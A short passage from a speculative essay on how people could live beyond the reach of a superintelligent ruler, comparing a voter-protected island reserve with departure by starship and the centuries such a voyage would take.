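The voters could make their permission more reliable, for example by requiring the consent of four-fifths of the electorate and a majority of the islanders to end the reserve. The machine could also remove its equipment from the island and let the islanders build their own defences. The harder it became for the ruler to return, the closer the reserve would come to a true outside. But voters who fear that an islander will engineer a virus would want at least some inspections, so the islanders would still be subject to one of the ruler's rules.

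Leaving for space is different because people may need the ruler's permission only once, to launch their starship. If they got too far away to catch, nobody could revoke their departure. A head start alone wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligence might build a faster ship. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the journey to the nearest star would take more than 400 years, so most of the people who lived beyond the ruler's reach would have been born on a ship they couldn't leave.
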